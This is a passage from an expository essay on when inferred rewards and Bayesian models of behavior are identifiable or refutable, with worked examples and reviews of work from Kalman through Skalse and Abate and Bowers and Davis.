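Alice is rational in both versions of the story, and only her beliefs and wants differ. So unknown beliefs can leave the reward uncertain even when the planner is perfectly rational. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew this would conclude that the person wanted a walk.

In Bayesian decision theory, the trade-off between beliefs and wants is exact. An agent doesn't know the state s, but has a *prior* q(s), its probability for each state before it sees any evidence. It then makes an observation x, which has probability f(x|s) in state s, a quantity called the likelihood. Finally, a loss L(s,a), the reverse of a reward, measures how bad action a is in state s. The agent chooses the action with the smallest value of

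Σ q(s) f(x|s) L(s,a)

where the sum runs over the states. Now take any function g(s) that is positive everywhere, multiply the prior by it and divide the loss by it:

q(s)g(s) × f(x|s) × L(s,a)/g(s) = q(s) f(x|s) L(s,a)

Every term in the sum is the same as before, so the best action after each observation is too. The new prior may not add up to 1, but dividing it by its total changes the sum for every action by the same factor, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, point out that the agent's assumed likelihood can be rescaled too. The agent's choices stay the same as long as the factors applied to the prior, the likelihood and the loss multiply to a constant.

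Suppose a mouse in a field can flee or stay, and a hawk may or may not be overhead. The mouse loses nothing if it makes the right choice. In the first row of this table, the mouse thinks hawks are rare but dreads them. The second row comes from multiplying the prior for a hawk by 9, dividing the loss from a hawk by 9, and rescaling the prior so that it adds up to 1.

| Probability of a hawk | Loss from staying with a hawk | Loss from fleeing without one | Expected loss of staying | Expected loss of fleeing |
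|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In both cases staying is twice as bad as fleeing. If the mouse then hears a sound, it should flee whenever the sound is more than half as likely when a hawk is present as when one isn't. This rule is the same in both cases, so an observer who sees only the mouse's best choices can't tell whether it thinks a hawk is likely or is especially afraid of one.

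The mouse's mistakes might distinguish the two cases, as they did for rewards. Suppose the mouse applies the softmax with σ = 1 to its expected losses after hearing the sound. When it is certain that there is no hawk, it flees by mistake 27 percent of the time in both cases. When it is certain that there is a hawk, the mouse that loses 2 by staying stays by mistake 12 percent of the time, and the mouse that loses 18 almost never does. But an observer can use this difference only if they trust the softmax to describe the mouse's mistakes.

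### The complete class theorem

People discussing whether all behavior is optimal under some beliefs often bring up a theorem from statistics. Abraham Wald proved the early versions in the 1940s. It concerns decision rules, which specify what to do after each possible observation. A rule's *risk* in a state is its average loss when that state is true. One rule *dominates* another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it.

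Suppose the mouse hears either a loud sound or a quiet one. The sound is loud 80 percent of the time if there is a hawk and 30 percent of the time if there isn't. With the losses of 18 and 1, the four simplest rules have these risks:

| Rule | Risk with a hawk | Risk without a hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Always flee | 0 | 1 |
| Flee only from loud sounds | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Flee only from quiet sounds | 14.4 | 0.7 |
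| Always stay | 18 | 0 |

All four rules are admissible except fleeing only from quiet sounds, which is worse than fleeing only from loud ones whether or not there is a hawk.

*On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives the conditions for the simplest version of the complete class theorem. If there are finitely many states and all losses are finite, every admissible rule minimizes expected loss under some prior. With two states, each rule can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its risks in those states. Choosing between rules at random fills in the space between the points, and the admissible rules lie on the lower left edge of the resulting shape. A straight line can touch the shape at any point on this edge without cutting through it, and the slope of the line gives the prior. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives the general version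 of this argument, which uses a hyperplane instead of a line when there are more states.

Infinitely many states require stronger conditions. A version in *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) requires the set of states to be compact, which for numbers on a line means bounded and including its endpoints. Each rule's risk must also vary continuously with the state, and the set of possible risks must include its lower boundary. Without such conditions, an admissible rule may not be optimal under any ordinary prior. For example, taking a noisy measurement at face value when the true quantity could be any number would require a prior spread evenly over an infinite line, which no ordinary prior can be. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) restores the link between admissibility and priors without these conditions, but only by allowing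 priors that give some states infinitely small probabilities.

Some papers omit the theorem's restriction to admissible decisions. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* cites the theorem as suggesting that any behavior, including pathological behavior, is optimal under some prior belief. This doesn't follow. With the losses and likelihoods above, no prior makes it optimal to flee only from quiet sounds, because fleeing only from loud ones is better whether or not there is a hawk. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* keeps the restriction.

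The broader claim becomes true if the researcher can also choose the losses and likelihoods. For example, fleeing only from quiet sounds is optimal for a mouse that thinks hawks usually approach quietly, and a loss of zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal, just as a constant reward does. *Is everyone Bayes?* (2011), a commentary on a dispute among psychologists, sketches a proof that a researcher who can freely choose the prior, the likelihood and the utilities can make any behavior consistent with Bayesian rationality.

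Even when the theorem applies, it proves only that a suitable prior exists. Any prior that puts the chance of a hawk between about 2 and 16 percent makes it optimal to flee only from loud sounds, so this behavior doesn't reveal exactly what the mouse believes. The mouse may not have a prior at all. As *A nonlinear updating algorithm captures suboptimal inference* points out, simpler algorithms that don't use priors or costs can produce Bayes-optimal behavior in most experiments. In psychiatry, it matters in practice whether a patient's unusual behavior comes from unusual beliefs or from broken reasoning. The review *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* says that broken reasoning probably accounts for drug-induced psychosis and dementia, even though a suitable choice of prior and utility could make these patients' behavior look optimal too.

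### Evidence from outside the choices

Researchers can limit these trade-offs by studying goals, perception or beliefs separately. Acerbi and colleagues suggest using an experiment's reward system to set the loss function. If a participant earns money for accurate answers, the researcher can assume they are trying to be accurate and attribute the remaining patterns in their answers to beliefs and perception. This assumes the participant adopts the goal the experimenter pays for, but some may care more about finishing early.

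Acerbi and colleagues also recommend measuring parts of the model in separate experiments. For example, a hearing test could show how well a person distinguishes loud sounds from quiet ones before the researcher tries to infer what they expect or fear. Steinhardt and Evans imagine an algorithm that infers a computer user's goals from their keystrokes. If the user keeps forgetting passwords, the algorithm may conclude that they like resetting them. A memory test would provide evidence that they are just forgetful. But knowing a person's limits doesn't always reveal the cause of their errors. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* describes a major problem in separating people's difficulties with Bayesian calculation from their failure to learn or recall the right prior.

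Goris, in *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information*, reports evidence that people's confidence may leave out the prior, even though asking people how confident they are seems a direct way to measure their beliefs. If so, a researcher who used confidence reports to determine the prior could get both the prior and the losses wrong.

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, used the trade-off between priors and costs to test whether people track the two separately. They looked for pairs of priors and costs that call for the same best policy, then switched people from one pair to the other. Someone who had learned the policy by trial and error would have no reason to change after the switch. Someone who tracked the prior and the cost separately would have to update both, and their behavior could shift during the update.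 They tried this on two tasks traditionally explained with Bayesian theory. The results supported the Bayesian account when people estimated intervals of time, but not when they adjusted their movements to a rotated view of their hand's position.

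## Which assumptions make an inferred reward refutable

Behavior can rule out a reward only if the researcher assumes a specific planner and limits which rewards are allowed. Engineers studied the effects of such limits decades before the term "inverse reinforcement learning" appeared.

### Kalman's question

A control law is a rule that sets a machine's response to its current state. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) wanted to find every cost function for which a given control law would be optimal. He assumed that the system and the control law were linear, and he allowed only quadratic cost functions, which grow with the square of the state and of the effort.

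Suppose a person is balancing a stick. Let x be how far it leans and u the push the person applies. Without a push, the lean grows in proportion to itself:

dx/dt = x + u

The person pushes back in proportion to the lean, so u = −kx. The lean then changes at the rate (1 − k)x, and the stick returns to upright for any k above 1.

A researcher proposes that the person minimizes the total of qx² + u² over time, where q is the cost of leaning relative to the cost of effort and can't be negative. If the stick starts with a lean of 1, the total cost is

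(q + k²) / (2(k − 1))

The best k is the one at which the derivative of this expression is zero, which gives

q = k² − 2k

Someone with k = 3 therefore behaves as if q were 3. But k = 1.5 would require q = −0.75, which would mean the person likes the stick to lean. Gentle pushes take less effort at each moment, but they have to go on for longer. Even if leaning costs nothing, k = 1.5 takes a total effort of 2.25, while k = 2 takes only 2, and any dislike of leaning favors an even faster return. So the researcher's hypothesis rules out every k between 1 and 2, although all these values keep the stick up, and a measurement of 1.5 would refute it.

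Kalman found a general version of this test that doesn't require proposing particular costs. It uses the *return difference*, which measures how strongly feedback suppresses disturbances of a given frequency. A stable control law is optimal for some cost of the allowed kind if and only if the absolute value of its return difference is at least 1 at every frequency. For the stick, the square of this value at frequency ω is (ω² + (k − 1)²)/(ω² + 1), which is at least 1 exactly when k is at least 2.

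The test disappears if the researcher allows one more term in the cost, the product of x and u. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, proved that with such terms, every linear control law that stabilizes the system is optimal for some positive quadratic cost. For k = 1.5, one such cost is

(u + x)² + 0.25x²

Since u + x is the stick's speed, this describes a person who dislikes fast movement and, to a lesser extent, leaning. The person may have these dislikes, but the fit is no evidence of them, because changing 0.25 to (k − 1)² would make any other k above 1 optimal.

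One of Zanon and Bemporad's proofs starts from the cost (u + kx)², which penalizes any departure from the observed control law and so resembles the reward made from the logarithm of the policy. Their guarantee lets engineers add safety limits to a controller that already works well, without changing how it behaves when the limits don't apply. But a scientist who accepts the same guarantee can no longer find that the hypothesis is wrong.

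An algorithm can return a cost even when no allowed cost fits the behavior. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) gives a condition for an exact quadratic cost to exist in tasks of fixed duration, and a method for finding the best approximation when none exists. If a researcher publishes only the resulting cost and not the remaining error, readers cannot tell whether the behavior met that condition.

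### Adding a cost after seeing the data

The animal's choices in the two-chamber box failed a similar test. If its reward depended only on the chamber, its odds of choosing B would be the same from both chambers, but they are 4 to 1 from A and 9 to 1 from B. The penalty of 0.41 for each move, which made the fit exact, is half the difference between the logarithms of these odds. Since some penalty or bonus for moving would have closed any gap, adding one turned the failed test into a measurement of how much the animal dislikes moving.

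Other additions work equally well. The animal might choose more carefully in B, with σ = 1 in A and σ = 0.63 in B. Or the psychologist may have overlooked its hunger. Suppose the animal is hungry in half of its sessions. It chooses B 99 percent of the time when it is hungry and 79 percent of the time when it isn't, whichever chamber it is in. A hungry animal is rarely in A, so most of the choices recorded there come from sessions when it wasn't hungry. Across all sessions, the animal chooses B 80 percent of the time from A and 90 percent of the time from B, as the psychologist observed. Yet for a given state of hunger, its reward depends only on the chamber.

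These explanations fit the original record equally well, but they imply different behavior in other comparisons. If hunger is responsible, the odds of choosing B should be the same from both chambers within any single session. The psychologist could test whether the animal dislikes moving by adding a third chamber, C, and letting the animal go directly from any chamber to any other. An animal in A has to move to reach either B or C, so the penalty doesn't affect its choice between them. If it prefers B to C by 3 to 1 from A, then with a penalty of 0.41 its odds of choosing B over C must be 4.5 to 1 when it is in B and 2 to 1 when it is in C. Even if the psychologist estimates the penalty again, the odds from A must equal the geometric mean of the other two.

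Researchers can reasonably add a movement cost to save a hypothesis. Astronomers also proposed Neptune to save a theory, and they had good reason to believe in it once they saw the planet where they had calculated it would be. But researchers shouldn't count the improved fit as evidence for a cost they chose to improve that fit.

### Unique rewards and refutable rewards

Researchers often respond to the charge of curve fitting by adding assumptions until only one reward fits. But a model can have a unique answer for every possible behavior, in which case no behavior can refute it. A model can also be easy to refute even though its parameters are impossible to estimate. The two-chamber box has examples of every combination, assuming that the animal is softly optimal and never completely avoids an action:

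| Allowed rewards | Policies they can fit | Does the policy identify the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Any reward for each action in each chamber | All | No |
| Any reward for staying, zero for moving | All | Yes |
| Any reward for each chamber | Those with equal odds of choosing B from both chambers | Yes, up to a constant |
| 0.9θ for each step that ends in B, minus θ for each step that begins there | Only choosing at random | No |

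The last row is a shaping bonus with an adjustable size, θ. The bonus never affects the animal's choices, so an animal that moves from A 80 percent of the time refutes the model whatever θ is. If the animal chose at random instead, the model would fit, but the psychologist would learn nothing about θ.

### What each assumption contributes

The animal's policy in this box consists of two probabilities, but a full account of them involves ten numbers: four rewards, four beliefs about how likely each action is to succeed, a discount factor and the amount of noise. The psychologist therefore has to make many assumptions before estimating anything.

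A common assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as the length of a route and the time it takes. This can make the reward identifiable and refutable. If five weights must account for the 3,000 probabilities in the 1,000-room maze, nearly all conceivable policies will contradict the model. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that such rewards are easier to interpret and that a smaller set of features makes identification easier. Researchers can check the assumption by seeing how much better a saturated model fits. But they need to choose the features in advance, because someone who tries a hundred features and keeps the best five has far more freedom to fit the data than someone who starts with five.

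Economists often use an *anchor action*, one whose reward they assume they know in every state. This leaves as many unknown rewards as there are free probabilities. If moving earns nothing, for example, the values of the two chambers must satisfy

V(A) = 0.9V(B) + 0.22

V(B) = 0.9V(A) + 2.30

where 0.22 and 2.30 come from the logarithms of the animal's probabilities of moving. The only solution is 12.08 and 13.18, and the rewards for staying follow from it. Any other probabilities would also have produced a solution, so the anchor makes the reward unique without making it refutable. Evidence for the anchor has to come from elsewhere. An experimenter could supply one by adding a lever to every chamber that ends the session with a fixed amount of food, and measuring all other rewards against that.

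Researchers also need to know what the agent believes about its environment. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, which means the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities, and the researcher can estimate those from data. Researchers can check beliefs by studying a situation where the reward is hardly in doubt. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players get a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. Researchers can then compare these beliefs with what happens on the court. Even if rational expectations holds for professionals, it might fail for a person learning an unfamiliar task.

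Researchers also usually assume the discount factor. According to Rawat and Rust, Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that behavior can identify it if the agent has rational expectations and the reward meets certain restrictions. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods treat the probability of a path as proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which tacitly assumes that the agent is myopic. Experimenters can measure discounting more directly by offering the same food after different delays. This would also show whether one discount factor is enough, which it isn't for people who discount hyperbolically.

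The choice of state variables is easy to overlook because researchers make it before they fit anything. The hungry animal shows that leaving out a variable can make a correct hypothesis look false. Including too many can make a false hypothesis look correct. If an animal always moves after staying for two steps, no reward that depends only on its chamber and action can explain the pattern, but one that also depends on its last two actions can. If a researcher kept adding history until no state occurred twice, a model with a separate reward for each action in each state could fit any record. To prevent this, researchers can specify the state variables before collecting data and test whether the animal responds to each one when everything else stays the same.

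### What a second environment adds

Instead of assuming more about the reward, researchers can watch the agent in two environments. Cao and colleagues proved when this is enough. In each environment, the behavior determines the reward once we know the values of the states. If the reward is the same in both, the two formulas for it must agree for every state and action:

σ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − β₁ Σ p₁(s′|s,a) V₁(s′) = σ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − β₂ Σ p₂(s′|s,a) V₂(s′)

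The subscripts refer to the two environments. There are |S| × |A| equations, and the only unknowns are the 2|S| values in V₁ and V₂. Cao and colleagues require the environments to be *value-distinguishing*: roughly, the actions must lead to sufficiently different states in the two environments, or the agent must discount differently, so that the equations can separate V₁ from V₂. Under this condition, either no reward fits both policies or exactly one does, up to a constant.

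Rolland and colleagues check the condition by putting the coefficients of the unknown values into a matrix and computing its rank, which is the number of independent equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1 for two environments, or 3|S| − 1 for three. Swapping the mouse's tunnels meets the condition, since there are two states and the matrix has rank 3. So a psychologist could work out the reward of every action in each chamber, up to a constant, from how the mouse chose before the swap and after it had learned of the change. This assumes that the mouse is softly optimal and that its reward didn't change.

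The theorem is relevant to the critics' charge because there may be no reward that fits both policies. The 1,000-room maze gives 4,000 equations, of which at most 1,999 are independent, so the two policies must satisfy at least 2,001 further conditions before any reward can fit them both. So even a completely unrestricted reward, which can fit any softly optimal behavior in one environment, can fail badly across two.

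In the two-chamber box, for example, the psychologist can make the future matter less by ending the session with probability one half after each step, which lowers the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.45. For any reward, this shifts the log odds of choosing B by the same amount from both chambers, so the odds from B must remain 2.25 times the odds from A. If the animal now moves from A to B with odds of 3 to 1, it must stay in B with odds of 6.75 to 1. Any other odds of staying would mean that, given the other assumptions, no reward explains both sets of choices.

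For two discount factors in the same environment, Rolland and colleagues' condition depends only on the differences between where the actions lead. These differences must form a matrix of rank |S| − 1. The box meets this condition because staying and moving lead to different chambers. An environment where every action sends the agent to a random room does not, because its actions do not differ in where they lead.

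A known deadline can replace a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove this for agents whose reward stays the same over time, provided the researcher knows what the final state is worth and the actions lead to sufficiently varied places. Suppose the animal knows that a session lasts exactly two steps and that nothing afterward matters. On the last step it has no future to consider, so its choices show how much more it likes one action than the other in each chamber. On the first step it also considers which chamber it will be in next. The change in its choices between the two steps therefore shows how much more it values being in one chamber than the other.

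These theorems have practical limits. If the two environments are very similar, small errors in the measured choice frequencies can cause large errors in the reward, even though the condition holds. Rolland and colleagues also warn that checking the rank can be misleading when researchers have only estimated the transition probabilities, because tiny changes in a matrix can alter its rank. When the data come from two people, the researcher has to assume that both want the same things.

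Some rewards remain unidentifiable however many environments the researcher uses. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an *exogenous* variable, one that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather or the stock market. An animal can't choose the weather, so its choices can't show how much it enjoys sunshine. Adding 100 to its reward on every sunny day wouldn't change its behavior. This ambiguity matters little for predicting what the animal will do, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the animal is better off in a sunnier place.

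### Predictions that don't require a unique reward

All the rewards that fit the behavior also predict the same effect for some changes other than locking the exit from B. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) showing that important classes of forecasts don't depend on the assumptions researchers use to select a reward, although others do.

Suppose the psychologist gives the two-chamber animal a treat worth 1 each time it stays in A. All the rewards that fitted its original behavior differ only by shaping bonuses, and adding the same treat to each of them doesn't change these differences. They therefore all predict that the animal will now move from A only 50 percent of the time, down from 80. To make this prediction, the psychologist has to know what the treat is worth to the animal, but not why it originally went to B.

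The predicted effect of doubling the animal's reward for staying in A depends on which action's reward is anchored at zero. If staying earns nothing, doubling its reward has no effect. If moving earns nothing, staying in A is mildly unpleasant, and doubling the unpleasantness makes the animal leave more often. The psychologist should therefore report any prediction about this change as a consequence of the chosen anchor.

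### When an assumption is slightly wrong

Researchers don't expect a model of human or animal planning to be exactly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) studied which errors in such a model are tolerable. They assumed that the researcher's algorithm has unlimited data but is wrong about how the agent produces its behavior. They judged the inferred reward by two standards. The looser one requires it to have the same optimal policies as the real reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

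The assumption that the agent is strictly optimal tolerates no errors under either standard. A noisier model tolerates many more. It applies the softmax to action values that assume the agent will choose perfectly from the next step onward, whereas the soft Bellman equation allows for future mistakes. The inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as the agent's most frequent actions in each state are the best ones, however it distributes its mistakes. To get the whole ranking right, though, the researcher can be wrong only about the amount of noise, σ, both with this model and with the one based on the soft Bellman equation. An error in σ is harmless because it only changes the units of the reward.

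Errors about discounting or about where actions lead (the transition probabilities) are more serious. Skalse and Abate proved that if the researcher gets either wrong, none of the standard models can guarantee even the right optimal policies, except in environments where actions make no difference. They found the discounting result surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. In a 2024 paper, they reported that even mild errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward, although they had earlier expected a small discounting error to do little harm.

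A small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward when the delay is long. Suppose an animal is indifferent between some food now and a different food in 20 steps. A psychologist who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the later food is worth 8.2 times as much. If the animal's discount factor is really 0.95, the later food is worth only 2.8 times as much.

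Shaping bonuses can make the error much larger. A bonus of βh(s′) − h(s) cancels out only if β is the agent's actual discount factor. If the psychologist's figure is too high by 0.01, a bonus that should have no effect leaves behind a real reward of 0.01h(s′) for reaching each state s′, which has no upper limit because h can be arbitrarily large. If h is 1,000 in some room, for example, the psychologist will treat two rewards as equivalent even though one gives the agent an extra 10 for getting there.

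Limiting the allowed rewards can prevent this. If the mouse's reward depends only on its chamber, a psychologist who assumes the wrong discount factor will misjudge how much the mouse likes the food, but will still conclude correctly that it prefers the food chamber. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold when the researcher restricts the reward, and give the example of an agent rewarded for only one particular transition. The discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so an error in it is harmless by their looser standard.

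Their theorems concern what a researcher can guarantee, so they also leave open how large the errors are in practice. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which Chan and colleagues (2021) tried IRL with a range of planners from behavioral psychology. Assuming the wrong planner led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the assumed planner became more accurate. Researchers can also be wrong about which options the agent thinks it has. Someone who walks past an unlocked door may not want what is behind it, or may not know that the door opens. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that some mistakes about the available options were catastrophic for the inferred reward.

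## What critics found when they re-examined Bayesian models of the mind

Theorems about priors and losses show how much freedom a researcher could have, but not how researchers have used it. Psychologists argued about that use in the early 2010s, after Bayesian models had spread from vision and movement to memory, language and reasoning.

A Bayesian model of the mind combines a prior, a likelihood and a loss, as in the example of the mouse and the hawk. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the *posterior*, the person's updated beliefs. A *choice rule* turns beliefs and losses into a response, for instance by always picking the best answer or by picking each answer with the probability that it is right. These models have the same freedom to fit behavior as an inferred reward, because the loss corresponds to the reward and the other parts correspond to the planner and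 the beliefs. A different prior can also make up for a different loss, as it did for the mouse.

Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argued that modelers had adjusted priors, likelihoods and loss functions until their models fitted the data, then treated the fit as evidence that people are close to optimal. They thought that if the results had been different, a different Bayesian model would have supported the same conclusion. They also argued that modelers rarely tested simpler alternatives, which often predicted the data equally well.

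### The expectation that objects move slowly

Low-contrast objects often seem to move more slowly than they really do, which may help explain why drivers speed up in fog. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained this illusion in 2002 with two assumptions. Low contrast makes a person's measurement of speed noisier, and people expect objects to move slowly. The noisier the measurement, the more the person relies on the expectation. Weiss and colleagues used a bell-shaped prior centered on zero. If this prior has variance s² and the noise has variance σ², a measured speed of m produces a perceived speed of

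m × s²/(s² + σ²)

Suppose s² is 16 and the measured speed is 10 degrees of visual angle per second. With a noise variance of 4, the object seems to move at 8 degrees per second. If low contrast raises the variance to 16, it seems to move at 5.

The same prior also explains why a thin rhombus moving horizontally seems to move diagonally when it is faint but not when it is bold, and why a fat rhombus seems to move horizontally either way. Weiss and colleagues could explain all these cases with one prior instead of a separate rule for each.

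Bowers and Davis objected that the prior had no support apart from the perceptions it was meant to explain. Weiss and colleagues had acknowledged having "no direct evidence" for it. They had also added a "gain control" function, which converts the contrast on the screen into perceived contrast, and Bowers and Davis argued that its only justification was that it improved the fit. The prior might also not be optimal, since an ideal observer could expect different speeds from an oncoming car and a leaf in the wind.

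Other experiments found the opposite illusion. Thompson, Brooks and Hammett reported in 2006 that low contrast makes slow objects seem slower but often makes fast objects seem faster. A prior that always favors lower speeds can't produce the second effect. Bowers and Davis point out that Simoncelli and another colleague, Alan Stocker, proposed a solution in which the prior increases at high speeds.

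Stocker and Simoncelli (2006) made the remark in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception* while discussing the limits of their study. None of their five subjects showed the reversed illusion, and Stocker and Simoncelli never adopted the rising prior. Still, their remark supports the critics, because it means that neither illusion could have refuted the general idea that people perceive speed by Bayesian inference.

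The study did test the specific model from 2002, and that model did badly. Stocker and Simoncelli showed people pairs of moving gratings (striped patterns) with various speeds and contrasts, asked which was faster, and let the answers determine the shape of the prior. To do this they had to separate the prior from the noise. In their model, the average error in perceived speed is

aσ²

where a is the slope of the logarithm of the prior around that speed. The slope is negative wherever the person expects lower speeds to be more common. A slope of −0.25 and a noise variance of 4 make an object seem 1 degree per second too slow, but so do a slope of −0.5 and a variance of 2. The size of the illusion therefore can't reveal both. However, a person with noisier measurements will also give less consistent answers when the same pair appears again, so the variability of the answers reveals the noise,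 and the illusion then reveals the slope.

All five people turned out to have priors that favored low speeds, as Weiss and colleagues had assumed, but the priors weren't bell-shaped and gave much more probability to high speeds. The bell-shaped prior implies that low contrast slows objects by the same proportion at every speed, since m doesn't appear in the fraction s²/(s² + σ²). In the experiment, the effect shrank as speed increased. The 2002 model, which has two free parameters, fitted much worse than the new one, which has 18. The new model still had far fewer parameters than it would need to fit each of the 72 conditions separately, and it accounted for the answers nearly as well as 72 separate curves with a total of 144 parameters.

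Stocker and Simoncelli still inferred the prior from the kind of judgment it was supposed to explain. They suggested a better test, using the prior and noise inferred for each person to predict what that person would see in other motion tasks. They warned that this might be difficult, since both could depend on details such as where the image falls on the retina. Experimenters have also tried to change the prior. After watching stimuli that moved fast more often than slowly, people gradually came to see faint, slow stimuli as if they expected higher speeds. This should happen if the expectation is real and learned from experience.

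The gain control function has some independent support. *Testing the Bayesian model of perceived speed* (Hürlimann, Kiper and Carandini, 2002) derived a formula for how perceived speed should depend on contrast, in which the effect of contrast levels off, and tested it on people's judgments. Stocker and Simoncelli later found that the noise fell with contrast, and that this matched a simple model of how neurons in the visual cortex respond. They still fitted the model's constants to each person's behavior, but the shape of the function came from neuroscience.

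Researchers can also measure the noise separately by testing how well people tell similar speeds apart. These tests became important because moving objects seem faster in the dark, while the Bayesian account seemed to predict that they should look slower, since people do worse on most tests of motion perception in dim light. This objection to the Bayesian account assumed that people also discriminate speeds less well in dim light, but the experiments in *Perceived speed at low luminance* (2022) showed that they do it better. They do so because a difference in apparent contrast gives them an extra clue, so the improvement isn't evidence that people measure motion itself more precisely in the dark.

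Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, answered the charge of unfalsifiability by distinguishing models from frameworks. A model makes specific assumptions about a specific phenomenon, and evidence can refute it. A framework is a perspective and a set of tools for building models, and scientists judge it by whether those models lead to successful new predictions. They cited the germ theory of disease as an example of a framework. Research on perceived speed fits their description well, since the data counted against a specific model with the bell-shaped prior, and researchers built a replacement within the same framework.

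In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) agreed that the important question about a framework is whether it is productive. But they returned to the gain control function, which Weiss and colleagues had never presented as central to their theory. Weiss and colleagues had instead emphasized, even in their title, that motion illusions are optimal percepts. If modelers can replace the prior and the likelihood while keeping this claim, a good fit supports it very little.

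### Goalkeepers who jump too soon

Another case from Bowers and Davis concerns the loss function, so it comes closest to inferring a reward. Soccer goalkeepers facing a penalty kick save more shots if they wait to see where the ball goes, yet they nearly always jump before they can tell. Kickers score most often by aiming at the upper corners but usually shoot low. Both groups are highly trained and have a lot of money at stake.

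Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie argued in 2009 that the goalkeepers and kickers are optimal after all, but care about more than stopping or scoring goals. A goalkeeper may feel worse about conceding a goal after standing still than after jumping. A kicker gets all the blame for missing the net, but can credit the goalkeeper if the shot is saved.

Suppose a goalkeeper's loss from conceding a goal is 1 after jumping and 1 + d after waiting, where d is the extra embarrassment. If kickers score 85 percent of the time when the goalkeeper jumps and 70 percent when the goalkeeper waits, the expected loss is 0.85 for jumping and 0.7(1 + d) for waiting. Jumping is optimal if d is more than about 0.21. If goalkeepers had waited, a smaller d would have made waiting optimal. Their choice therefore gives a bound on their embarrassment but can't count against the claim that they choose optimally.

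Bowers and Davis consider embarrassment a reasonable explanation of the goalkeepers' behavior, but they object that Bar-Eli and colleagues could have called anything the goalkeepers did optimal. They cite no separate measurement of the goalkeepers' feelings. Researchers could get some evidence by checking whether goalkeepers wait more often in training, with no spectators and a coach who counts only saves. If they don't, embarrassment is a less convincing explanation.

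### Assumptions that change between tasks

Modelers sometimes needed an assumption for one task and its opposite for another. Psychologists have long used the Wason card task to show how badly people reason. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other." They should check the 7, since an A on its back would break the rule. Instead they often choose the 2, which can't break the rule.

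Oaksford and Chater proposed in 1994 that people choose the cards that are most useful for finding out whether A and 2 tend to go together. If As and 2s are rare, the 7 almost certainly doesn't have an A on its back, whether or not As and 2s go together, so turning it over reveals little. The A and the 2 are then the most informative cards, and people usually choose them.

Bowers and Davis point out that the letter A and the number 2 aren't rare among the four cards on the table. When researchers applied the same theory to 65 experiments in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from an "if" statement, they had to assume that the events were common. Oaksford and Chater replied that people bring different expectations to the card task because it presents the rule as a conjecture to test, while the other experiments present it as a fact. This may be true, but the modelers introduced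 the distinction in response to the data, and Bowers and Davis cite no separate measurement of how rare participants thought the symbols were.

*The Bayesian boom* (Hahn, 2014) defends Bayesian research by comparing it with earlier work. The psychology of logical reasoning had been a collection of qualitative effects. After Oaksford and Chater's paper, researchers often tested detailed quantitative predictions, and rival theories began to make them too.

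The Bayesian reader, Dennis Norris's model of how people recognize printed words, has both measured and adjustable parts. Its prior for each word was originally based on a count of how often the word appears in the language. But people also recognize words faster if they learned them early in life or have just seen them flashed on a screen, and Norris suggested that both effects could work through the prior. Bowers and Davis add that Norris and colleagues changed how the model represents letters when the original version couldn't explain why seeing "talbe" helps people recognize "TABLE." Griffiths and colleagues, who include Norris, reply that the builders of rival models have the same freedom and make worse use of it. Recognition speed depends on the logarithm of a word's frequency, and builders of neural network models put the logarithm in because it fits. In the Bayesian reader, the logarithm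 follows from using frequency as the prior. This is a good defense of the frequency counts but does less to justify the later additions.

### Whether simpler rules predict as well

Even a model with a measured prior may have a simpler alternative. In 2006 Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked students to predict quantities such as how long a man would live, given that he was 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96. The prior in their Bayesian model was the distribution of actual life spans, and its prediction was the median of the posterior. These predictions were often close to the students' answers. Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that people have accurate knowledge of such distributions and use it almost optimally.

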